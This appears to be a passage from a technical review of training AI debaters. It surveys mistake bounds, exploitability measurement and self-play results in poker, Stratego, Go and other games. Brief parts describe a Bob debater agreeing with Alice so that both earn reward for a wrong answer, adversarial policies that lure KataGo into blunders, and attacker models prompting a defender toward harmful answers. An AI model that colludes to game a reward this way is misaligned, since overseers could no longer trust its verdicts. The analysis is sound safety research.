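The learner's choices select the path, while an adversary chooses the questions and verdicts. Because the learner never sees a correct answer, the adversary can decide at the end which of the remaining rules was the real one. The paper proves that this dimension equals the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic cooperating learner can guarantee. The best learner tracks how many mistakes it would have made under each remaining rule and always makes the move with the lowest worst-case total.

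A simple example has a single question and 20 possible arguments. Either the judge always says no, or there is one special argument and the judge says yes whenever a debater uses it. Alice and Bob can test two arguments per debate, so they can test all 20 in ten debates. If Alice answers yes in five of those debates and no in the other five, she makes exactly five mistakes whatever the correct answer is. The dimension is 5, and with a million possible arguments it would be 250,000. The dimension can therefore be as large as the search problems in earlier sections unless the rules have more structure.

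A mistake bound also doesn't limit how many debates learning takes, because a learner that makes only one mistake may make it in the millionth debate, when an unfamiliar question first comes up.

### How regret limits mistakes

When the debaters oppose each other, regret gives a bound. Call a round irrefutable if Alice gives the correct answer and her arguments win whatever Bob says, and let U be the number of such rounds. Alice's regret is the number of rounds she loses, since she would lose none if she knew the rule. Bob's regret is the number he loses minus U, because nobody could have won those rounds for him. Irrefutable rounds contain no mistakes, and exactly one debater loses each round, so over T rounds

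$$\text{mistakes}\le T-U=\text{Alice's regret}+\text{Bob's regret}.$$

This connects directly with equilibrium learning if the questions come at random from a fixed pool. Alice's best strategy in hindsight is then to play honestly, and Bob's is to refute whatever can be refuted, so on average these regrets equal the usual ones. Total regret is T times the exploitability gap of the average policies. The expected share of wrong answers is therefore at most that gap, so with a gap of 0.01, at most 1% of answers are wrong on average.

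The bound applies only if the judge follows the same rule every time, the correct answer is always defensible, and both regrets are low. Learning a separate table for each question cannot meet the last condition if questions never repeat.

### Two arguments and a Bob who agrees

Lechner and colleagues show that the debaters' objectives matter in a game with one question and two possible arguments. If Alice uses the good argument, the judge announces the correct answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the other one, the judge repeats whatever Bob says. Suppose the correct answer is yes:

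| Alice's answer and argument | Verdict if Bob agrees with her | Verdict if Bob contradicts her |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, good argument | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, other argument | Yes | No |
| No, good argument | Yes | Yes |
| No, other argument | No | Yes |

Alice doesn't know which answer is correct or which argument is good. She picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random, keeps it as long as she wins, and switches to an untried one when she loses. She loses at most 1.5 rounds on average, and no strategy has a lower worst-case average.

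Now suppose Bob wants to minimise the number of rounds he loses in the worst case. In the worst case, Alice is right from the start and he loses every round whatever he does, so by this standard all his strategies are equally good, including agreeing with her every time. If he always agrees and she starts with the last combination, she wins every round with the wrong answer. She starts with that combination with probability 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. It is about T/3 if we also count the runs in which she reaches that combination after first losing with the third.

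If Bob minimises worst-case regret, he contradicts Alice every time. He then wins whenever winning is possible, and Alice loses with every combination except the first. The expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long the game lasts. The exact value is 1, because one of the three losing combinations has the correct answer.

The failure comes from judging Bob only by his worst case, which gives him no reason to prefer winning. Ordinary self-play rewards him for each win, so he would soon learn that contradicting Alice increases his reward. He would also learn this under the low-regret algorithms for game trees.

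### Opponents and partners

A second example shows that minimising worst-case regret isn't always enough. One question has an unknown answer, which the judge announces after any debate about it. There are also infinitely many ordinary questions, whose answer is always no. Each ordinary question has two possible arguments, a good one and one that Bob can refute, and which argument is good varies from question to question.

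If every round brings a new ordinary question, Alice has to guess the good argument and loses half the time, so no strategy can guarantee her regret below T/2 over T rounds. Always guessing at random on the special question also keeps her regret within T/2, so it counts as optimal. But if the special question comes up in every round, she makes T/2 mistakes on average, while cooperating debaters make at most one because they remember the first verdict.

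Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate might be promising. But an opposing Alice who remembered that verdict would also make at most one mistake and have the same worst-case regret, so the example doesn't show that opponents have to fail. Cooperation is also hard to reward, because the partners are supposed to minimise mistakes and a trainer who sees only verdicts can't count them. If the trainer rewarded both debaters whenever the verdict matched Alice's answer, Bob could agree with her as in the previous example, and both would get full reward for a wrong answer.

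### What wrong verdicts cost

All these bounds assume that the judge applies the rule correctly. If up to k verdicts can be wrong, an adversary in the game with 20 arguments can turn the first k yes verdicts into no, so the debaters have to try every argument more than k times before they can rule it out. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every dimension d there are games in which any learner makes on the order of kd mistakes. With d = 5 and k = 100, their proof gives about 500 mistakes in 2,000 debates, so about 25% of the answers are wrong even though at most 5% of the verdicts are.

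In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the share of wrong predictions can approach the share of wrong labels. In debate, however, one wrong verdict can hide the only evidence that an argument works.

Cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd in any such game. They run 4k copies of the best learner for a perfect judge, answer with the majority, and let one randomly chosen copy conduct each debate. Only that copy learns from the verdict, so k wrong verdicts can affect at most k copies. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least k of the wrong copies have received only correct verdicts. With probability at least 1/4, one of these copies conducts the debate, and each can be wrong in at most d of the debates it conducts.

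In another of the paper's examples, all questions have the same answer. For each question, the judge's rule gives that answer after three of the four possible exchanges of arguments, and the debaters can't tell which is the exception. With a perfect judge, cooperating debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average. If a random third of the verdicts always favour the wrong answer and no question repeats, each verdict is right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, whatever the debaters say. Every pair of strategies is then an exact equilibrium, and half of Alice's answers are wrong.

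## Experiments in games small enough to solve

Ordinary games may be much easier to learn than the worst cases that determine the general bounds. In a small game, a program can compute the exploitability gap exactly, so researchers can measure how close to equilibrium a learner gets. The usual test games use cards, dice or hidden moves.

Kuhn poker has three cards. Each player puts one chip in the pot, gets one card and may bet one more chip. The higher card wins unless someone folds. Leduc poker has six cards in three ranks and a second round of betting after a public card appears. In liar's dice, the players roll in secret and take turns making increasingly high claims about how many dice show a certain face, until one calls the other a liar.

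*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) added five much larger games. One is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are phantom tic-tac-toe, dark hex and an "abrupt" version of each, all played on a three-by-three board where the players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must pick another, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn.

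| Game | Information sets, both players | XA + YB | (XA + YB)/ε² at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 24 | 2,400 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 2,184 | 218,400 |
| Liar's dice, one six-sided die each | 24,576 | 49,140 | 4.9 million |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | at least 6.0 million | at least 6.0 × 10^8 |
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 31.5 million | 3.1 × 10^9 |
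| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | at least 27.3 million | at least 2.7 × 10^9 |

To find the gap, a program fixes Bob's policy and calculates how likely each hidden position is at each of Alice's information sets. It then works backward from the end of the game to find Alice's best response, and swaps the roles to find Bob's. On the larger games, OpenSpiel, the standard software library in this field, ran out of memory on a machine with 256 GB. Rudolph and colleagues use the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times smaller than the game tree, and compute the gap in 30 to 90 seconds.

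Papers use different scales, so the gaps below are converted to payoffs between 0 and 1. A Leduc player can win or lose at most 13 antes (opening stakes), so payoffs span 26 antes, and a total possible gain of one ante becomes a gap of 1/26, or about 0.038.

### Tabular learners with different guarantees

Fiegel and colleagues ran IXOMD, Balanced OMD, Balanced FTRL and Adaptive FTRL on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and six-sided liar's dice, and measured the gap of the average policies. Each player in liar's dice has 12,288 information sets, and IXOMD's bound is larger than the others by about that factor, ignoring powers of H. Yet all four algorithms performed similarly. Adaptive FTRL was a little worse, and a variant with a lower initial learning rate was slightly better than the rest on average.

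The algorithms beat their bounds in large part because their learning rates were tuned. With the rates from the theorems, they did barely better than the bounds, because those rates are set for the worst game of a given size. Fiegel and colleagues therefore searched for the best rate for each algorithm in each game. Balanced FTRL's theorem requires about 620 million games to guarantee ε = 0.1 in Leduc poker with 98% confidence, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

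In balanced trees, IXOMD's extra factor is explained by loose bounds. The tree of liar's dice is unbalanced, since half of the 4,095 possible bidding sequences start with the lowest bid and only one starts with the highest, but tuned IXOMD still performed about as well as the other algorithms. The powers of X in the published bounds therefore poorly predict which algorithm will need the fewest games.

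Sampling noise seems to be the main obstacle in these games. In liar's dice with one four-sided die each, Liu and colleagues could solve the game within 50 rounds when the learner received the results of all possible moves. The best learner trained only on its own games ended with a gap of about 0.08.

### Does the gap fall like 1/√t?

Rudolph and colleagues also solved the board games with methods that go through every information set in each round. These were the gaps after 512 rounds:

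| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.29 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.19 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| Dark hex | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |

If the gap after t rounds is c/√t, then in the first three games c is between 2.3 and 6.5 for fictitious play and between 0.24 and 0.67 for CFR. For fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, c is 0.67. For discounted CFR, which gives old regrets less weight, c would be 0.01 to 0.02 in the first three games. These small values suggest that discounted CFR converges faster than 1/√t in these games, but with one measurement per game we can't distinguish a faster rate from a smaller constant.

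In dark hex, unlike in poker, the first player has a fixed plan that always wins, so neither player has to randomise. An open debate is closer to dark hex in this respect.

The measured constants are far smaller than the worst-case bounds allow. After 512 rounds of CFR on phantom tic-tac-toe, the measured gap is 0.011, while the standard bound is about 800,000. Since no gap can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative until it falls below 1, which takes about 3 × 10^14 rounds.

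These results don't carry over directly to judged debates, because every round in these experiments uses the outcomes of all possible games. The number of games needed to learn from single noisy verdicts still includes a factor of 1/ε².

### Neural networks in Leduc poker

Heinrich and Silver trained neural fictitious self-play on Leduc poker and reached an exploitability of 0.06. If the unit is the ante, this is a gap of about 0.005. Larger networks did better. Fictitious play with a table typically took about 1,000 full passes through the game tree to get as close to equilibrium.

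For a gap that small, (XA + YB)/ε² gives about 100 million games. OpenSpiel's standard example trains neural fictitious self-play on Leduc for 20 million games. If that run reaches a similar gap, using a network reduces the worst-case count for a table by a factor of only about five. So small a reduction is plausible because Leduc has few positions to generalise between.

Neural networks can slow learning. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that in the H-or-T game, ordinary fictitious play converged within 200 iterations, while the neural version took more than 3,000.

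Actor-critic methods don't use the average policy. An actor network chooses moves, a critic network predicts their payoffs, and training makes the actor favour moves that the critic rates above average. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, tried three versions of this training rule on Leduc poker, lowering the actor's learning rate to zero over 20 million steps. Neural fictitious self-play improved faster at first, but in the long run the actors' latest policies came about as close to equilibrium as the average policy from neural fictitious self-play, although one of the three rules seemed to stall. The paper's theory doesn't explain this result, because its regret bound contains a term that grows in proportion to the number of rounds and so doesn't imply convergence.

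### A learned baseline

*DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) combines outcome sampling with neural networks. To make the importance-weighted estimates less noisy, it adds a baseline, a network that predicts each move's payoff. It then divides only the difference between the prediction and the result by the move's probability.

Suppose Alice makes a certain statement 10% of the time and wins 60% of those debates. Without a baseline, she records 1/0.1 = 10 when she makes the statement and wins, and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6 with a variance of 5.64. With a baseline of 0.6, she records 0.6 when she says something else, 0.6 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.6 when she makes the statement and wins, and 0.6 − 0.6/0.1 = −5.4 when she makes it and loses. The average is still 0.6, and the variance falls to 2.4.

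In Leduc poker, Steinberger and colleagues report that DREAM needed about a hundredth as many samples as neural fictitious self-play. DREAM performed poorly without its baseline.

Debate might benefit less from a baseline than poker does, because an inconsistent judge can give different verdicts on the same transcript, and a baseline can't predict which one. A poker payoff is certain once the cards and moves are known. In the example, the remaining variance of 2.4 comes from not knowing who will win after the statement. If the verdict were certain at that point, an accurate baseline would remove all the variance.

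DREAM's guarantee also remains weak. It contains the factor (A/e)^d, where A is the number of options, e is the share of moves made at random and d is the number of decisions a player can face in one game. For Leduc poker with half the moves random, this factor is 6^4, or about 1,300, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 3 × 10^10 games.

### Learning without importance weights

*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removes the division. Alice explores with a policy that never changes, while Bob plays his current one. At each position they reach, a value network estimates how much better each option is for Alice than following her current policy, and she adds these differences to her regrets. Information sets that she rarely explores accumulate smaller regrets, but the regrets of all options at an information set shrink by the same factor. Regret matching uses only their proportions,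 so the shrinkage doesn't distort her policy.

The effect on the variance of the regret estimates is dramatic:

| Game | ESCHER | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 5.3 | 280 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 4.6 × 10^7 |
| Dark hex, 4 by 4 | 0.18 | 2.8 × 10^8 |
| Dark hex, 5 by 5 | 0.13 | 5.3 × 10^8 |

But lower variance did not clearly shrink the gap in small games. McAleer and colleagues compared tabular versions of ESCHER, DREAM and plain outcome sampling on Leduc poker, liar's dice and a small game of battleship, giving ESCHER and DREAM exact values instead of learned ones. ESCHER was competitive with the other two. The researchers suspect variance matters more for neural networks, because it can make training unstable.

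ESCHER's regret grows like √T, but the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest probability with which exploration reaches any information set. The guarantee therefore still requires many games when some positions are rarely reached. Training the value network also takes separate games. In the larger experiments, each iteration used 1,000 games to learn values and another 1,000 trajectories per player to learn regrets. In a debate, those values would have to be learned from verdicts, so the judge's noise would also affect the value network's training.

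### The policy-gradient comparison

Policy-gradient methods are a simpler alternative. They raise the probability of moves that did better than expected. The versions that Rudolph and colleagues favour also limit the size of each update and add an entropy bonus, which is a reward for staying unpredictable. Many researchers had dismissed policy-gradient methods for games with hidden information because ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without reaching equilibrium.

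Rudolph and colleagues compared three such methods (PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent) with neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD, which is a less standard policy-gradient method. For each algorithm and each of the five large games, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. They did 7,000 runs in total, each of 10 million steps.

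The three policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four methods beat them. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes matched or came close to them. ESCHER did badly in every game despite its low variance. PSRO's median setting had a gap of about 1, the worst possible, in all four board games. When Rudolph and colleagues allowed up to 160,000 games per best response instead of 8,000, PSRO did even worse, probably because fewer rounds fit into the 10 million steps.

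The entropy bonus had a large effect. The best results came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. These low defaults may be why earlier studies found the methods weak. The bonus's large effect is also consistent with the theory of last-iterate convergence, which relies on a similar penalty.

To check their code, Rudolph and colleagues reproduced earlier results for magnetic mirror descent. After 10 million steps, its approximate gap was 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. A game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so 10 million steps is at most 2 million games. For a gap of 0.14, (XA + YB)/ε² gives at least 300 million games. In abrupt dark hex, 10 million steps can reach at most 10 million of the 27 million information sets, so the network had no data on most of them.

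This is good evidence that networks can learn from far fewer games than a tabular learner needs in the worst case. It doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from generalisation, because the games may be easier than the worst case, and the comparison included no tabular learner that saw only sampled games.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. Four of the five games are similar, and the study included only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. Preliminary experiments also suggested that all the methods would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. Still, the results are a better guide to large games than rankings from Leduc poker, where a learner must find precise probabilities at a few hundred positions that keep coming up. In a large game, it needs to play well at positions it has never seen.

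### What changes when a judge decides

The figures from these experiments leave out most of the games played to find good settings. The first stage of Rudolph and colleagues' search used 150 runs, or 1.5 billion steps, for each algorithm and game, and they picked the best settings by computing the exact gaps. Fiegel and colleagues also tuned their tabular learners on games whose gaps they could compute. In debate, every training run would need its own verdicts, and a trainer couldn't compute the gap at the end.

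The trainer could only estimate a lower bound on a debater's exploitability, by freezing the debater and training an opponent against it, as UK AISI suggests. Steinberger and colleagues used this method in a poker game too large for an exact calculation. Each measurement took about 26 million training steps and another million hands of play.

In card games, the rules determine the winner of every finished hand, so they can't show what happens when a judge is inconsistent or when a debater learns to exploit a judge's mistakes.

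These games also offer few options. A Leduc player chooses among at most three moves, so even a random player soon tries every reply. Success at poker is therefore little evidence that self-play would find the one reply that refutes a false argument among thousands of plausible ones.

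## Trained systems in games too large to solve

Large board and strategy games offer far more choices than Leduc poker. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, and then they take turns moving. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. Each player can arrange their pieces in more than 10^33 ways, and the game tree has about 10^535 nodes. As in debate, the payoff comes only at the end, which in Stratego is often after hundreds of moves.

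### Stratego

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepMind's program DeepNash by self-play alone. Their learning rule, R-NaD, changes the payoffs. A player loses reward for making a move more often than a fixed reference policy would, and the opponent gains the same amount. With these payoffs, the players' policies converge instead of cycling. The policy they reach becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games with exact updates, the successive policies provably approach equilibrium, but the proof doesn't cover a neural network. Training took 7.21 million steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games.

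DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place in its all-time ranking. Google DeepMind (2022) cited the ranking as a sign that DeepNash was hard to exploit. But *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

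Ataraxos was the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. It needed 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. It cost less than $8,000 to train, while the researchers who built it estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million or more. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and training penalizes both for becoming too predictable. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training. When the researchers weakened the penalty too quickly, the policy lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit. During a match, Ataraxos also uses a third network to predict the hidden pieces, and plays out candidate moves from those predictions.

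Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew it would not adapt to him, so he could reuse any weakness he found. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen.

### Real-time strategy and poker

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used simpler training. In Generals.io, two armies spread across a grid, and each player sees only the cells near its own. They trained a network with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, playing only against its current version and receiving a payoff only for winning or losing. An untrained agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy base, so it has almost nothing to learn from. They therefore placed the bases a few cells apart at first and increased the distance as the agent improved. A debate trainer could likewise begin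 with short debates.

The project's walkthrough, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports a total of 260 billion timesteps. At about 730 turns per game, that is a few hundred million games. The agent led the public ranking for ten weeks and won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever.

Straka and colleagues deployed a network whose parameters were averaged over roughly the last thousand updates. After the early stages of training, it beat the latest network by 65 rating points on average, which means winning about 59% of games. Averaging parameters can work because successive versions from one run differ only slightly, though the result is not the average policy of the regret theorems. The researchers suspect that the averaged network keeps replies to opponents that the latest network no longer meets, which would help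 against the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared.

In StarCraft II, a player commands hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league, a more elaborate method related to policy-space response oracles. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes the league's three kinds of agents. Main agents train to beat all the other agents, main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole league. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation network so that they would find new strategies.

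AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of rated human players, and *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that it reached this level only by starting from the human games. Each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft, or about 10 million matches if a match takes ten minutes. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports 25.7 million matches in 57 days for another program trained in a league. Of the 583 agents in that league, 452 were exploiters. Filling in the payoff table took about 4 million more matches, or 24 for each pair of agents.

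No-limit Texas hold'em has a game tree of about 10^164 nodes. Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, used counterfactual regret minimization to compute a strategy in advance and then solved parts of the game again during play. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that needs no search. Their method, VRPO, modifies PPO to reduce one source of noise. Poker players have to randomise, so the result of a move depends partly on which later moves the players happen to draw. VRPO averages over those later choices, using a second network that sees both hands and predicts the payoff of every option. This would probably help less in an open debate, where good play doesn't have to be random.

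After 328 million hands, the network beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by 0.033 ± 0.019 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet). Fan and Farina don't consider that a decisive win.

### How this compares with the worst case

A rough lower limit on the number of information sets is enough for a comparison. In Stratego, every arrangement of a player's own pieces is a separate information set, so each player has at least 10^33. In Generals.io, two options at each of 730 turns would give about 10^219, and in StarCraft, two options at each of 100 decisions would give 10^30. A hold'em player cannot see the opponent's two cards, which could be any of at most 1,225 pairs, so the game's 10^164 nodes form about 10^161 information sets. At ε = 0.1, (XA + YB)/ε² is at least a hundred times these figures.

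| Program | Game | Games of self-play | Worst-case count for a table, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | Stratego | 5.5 billion | at least 10^35 |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 163 million | at least 10^35 |
| Agent of Straka and colleagues | Generals.io | a few hundred million | at least 10^221 |
| TStarBot-X | StarCraft II | 25.7 million | at least 10^32 |
| VRPO | No-limit hold'em | 328 million | about 10^163 |

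Ataraxos learned to beat a world champion with about 10^27 times fewer games than the formula gives. Its training games covered a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, so it must play well in positions it did not train on. This is strong evidence that networks can learn good play in huge games with far fewer training games than the worst case requires.

The two columns measure different things, because the formula is for an ε-equilibrium and nobody knows how close these programs are to one. In hold'em, ε = 0.1 is also a very easy target. With the usual stacks of 200 big blinds, payoffs span 400 big blinds, and a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. Two such players have an exploitability gap of about 0.004, so they meet the target without having learned anything. Debate verdicts can cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so the same ε is a meaningful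 target there.

One person would need about 6,800 working years to judge 163 million debates at five minutes per verdict.

### Why winning doesn't measure the distance

A policy's ranking can improve while its exploitability gap stays the same, because the ranking depends on the opponents it has played and the gap depends on the most damaging opponent it could face. Suppose a learner of rock-paper-scissors switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so the record looks like steady progress, yet the gap between two copies of any version is 1, the largest possible. A player at equilibrium has a less impressive record because it breaks even against everyone.

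Sokota and colleagues saw a related effect in Ataraxos. Its search normally stays close to the move network's choices. When they removed that restriction, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 that the network achieved without search. The search had found moves that worked against the network's own play but failed against other opponents.

Some weaknesses rarely show up in ordinary play. DeepNash at first gave every legal move at least a small probability, even terrible ones. An opponent who avoided fights and kept making harmless moves would eventually profit from one of these mistakes. Perolat and colleagues fixed this by removing moves with very low probability.

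Niemeijer's match is better evidence than a ranking because he was free to look for weaknesses. But he is one person, and 20 games gave him little chance to experiment. Perolat and colleagues say that computing a best response in Stratego is intractable, so a stricter test requires training an opponent to exploit the system's weaknesses.

### Trained exploiters

UK AISI suggests testing debate by training an exploiter against a frozen player, a method that has already exposed weaknesses in strong game programs. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) reports such tests on programs built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for chess and Go. The exploiter learned to beat them in both games. Letting the programs search longer before each move only delayed the exploit. In Go, the exploiter took advantage of how the program handled scoring at the end of the game.

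In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with an adversary that won more than 97% of games against it when it ran at superhuman settings. The adversary isn't good at Go, and wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders. People can learn its strategy and use it without a computer's help, and it also works against other superhuman programs. If the adversary plays both colours equally often, a 97% win rate means two copies of KataGo have an exploitability gap of at least 0.94.

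KataGo's failure matters for debate because Go, like an open debate, hides nothing from either player. Hidden information and the difficulty of mixing moves in the right proportions therefore can't explain the failure. A judge who watched KataGo play only strong, conventional opponents would have had no reason to suspect this weakness.

Defences have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks were variations of the "cyclic" attack, in which stones form a ring on the board. The repeated rounds resemble double oracle, but the program learned to answer the attacks it had seen without learning a general defence.

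Poker has a test that takes less computation, called local best response. *OpenHoldem* (2020) explains that it looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets afterwards. Even so, *DeepStack* (2017) reports that older competition programs lost four times as much against it as they would have lost by folding every hand. Those programs had solved a simplified version of poker, and an opponent could play in ways that version left out.

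The same test lost to DeepStack by more than 0.35 big blinds per hand. This is encouraging, but it doesn't put an upper bound on DeepStack's exploitability. If the players swap seats, a copy of DeepStack would break even against it on average, so a best response would do at least as well. The test therefore fell at least 0.35 big blinds per hand short of a best response, and its loss doesn't show how much a better exploiter would win.

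Better tests take a lot of time. For sequential games with continuous choices, such as the size of a bet, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) reports that a training run takes less than 4 hours, while computing a best response takes up to 24 hours. In debate, a convincing test could take more human time than the training it checks.

### Language models

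Language models start with extensive knowledge from human text, so AlphaStar, which began by imitating people, is a closer precedent for them than Ataraxos. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models by self-play, mostly to improve the models' general abilities.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays multi-turn, two-player zero-sum language games against copies of itself and learns from the outcomes by reinforcement. Self-play kept improving the model, but training against a fixed opponent failed. *GameSmith* (2026) scales up this kind of training with synthesised games. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a single model sets tasks as the challenger and solves them as the solver. Each update adds the solver's loss to a weighted challenger loss and takes one gradient step on the shared parameters.

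*SPIRAL* mainly reports that reasoning skills learned in the games carry over to other tasks. This isn't evidence about equilibrium, because a model can gain such skills while its strategy in the games remains easy to beat. Researchers could check for equilibrium directly in a game as small as Kuhn poker by obtaining a model's move probabilities at all 12 information sets and computing the exploitability gap exactly. Repeating this during training would also reveal any cycling.

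*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) addresses equilibrium more directly. In its game, an attacker writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a defender tries to answer safely. According to a theorem in the paper, the defender is safe at the game's equilibrium. In training, the defender's win rate settled near 100%, and the researchers take this as a sign that training had moved towards the safe defender the theorem predicts.

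A defender at equilibrium might well have such a record, but so would a mediocre defender whose attacker had stopped finding new attacks. KataGo's record also looked excellent until somebody trained an opponent specifically to beat it. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers would have to freeze the defender and train new attackers against it, preferably from several starting points.

For debate itself there is even less to go on, because Guan and Hou's training runs were so short.
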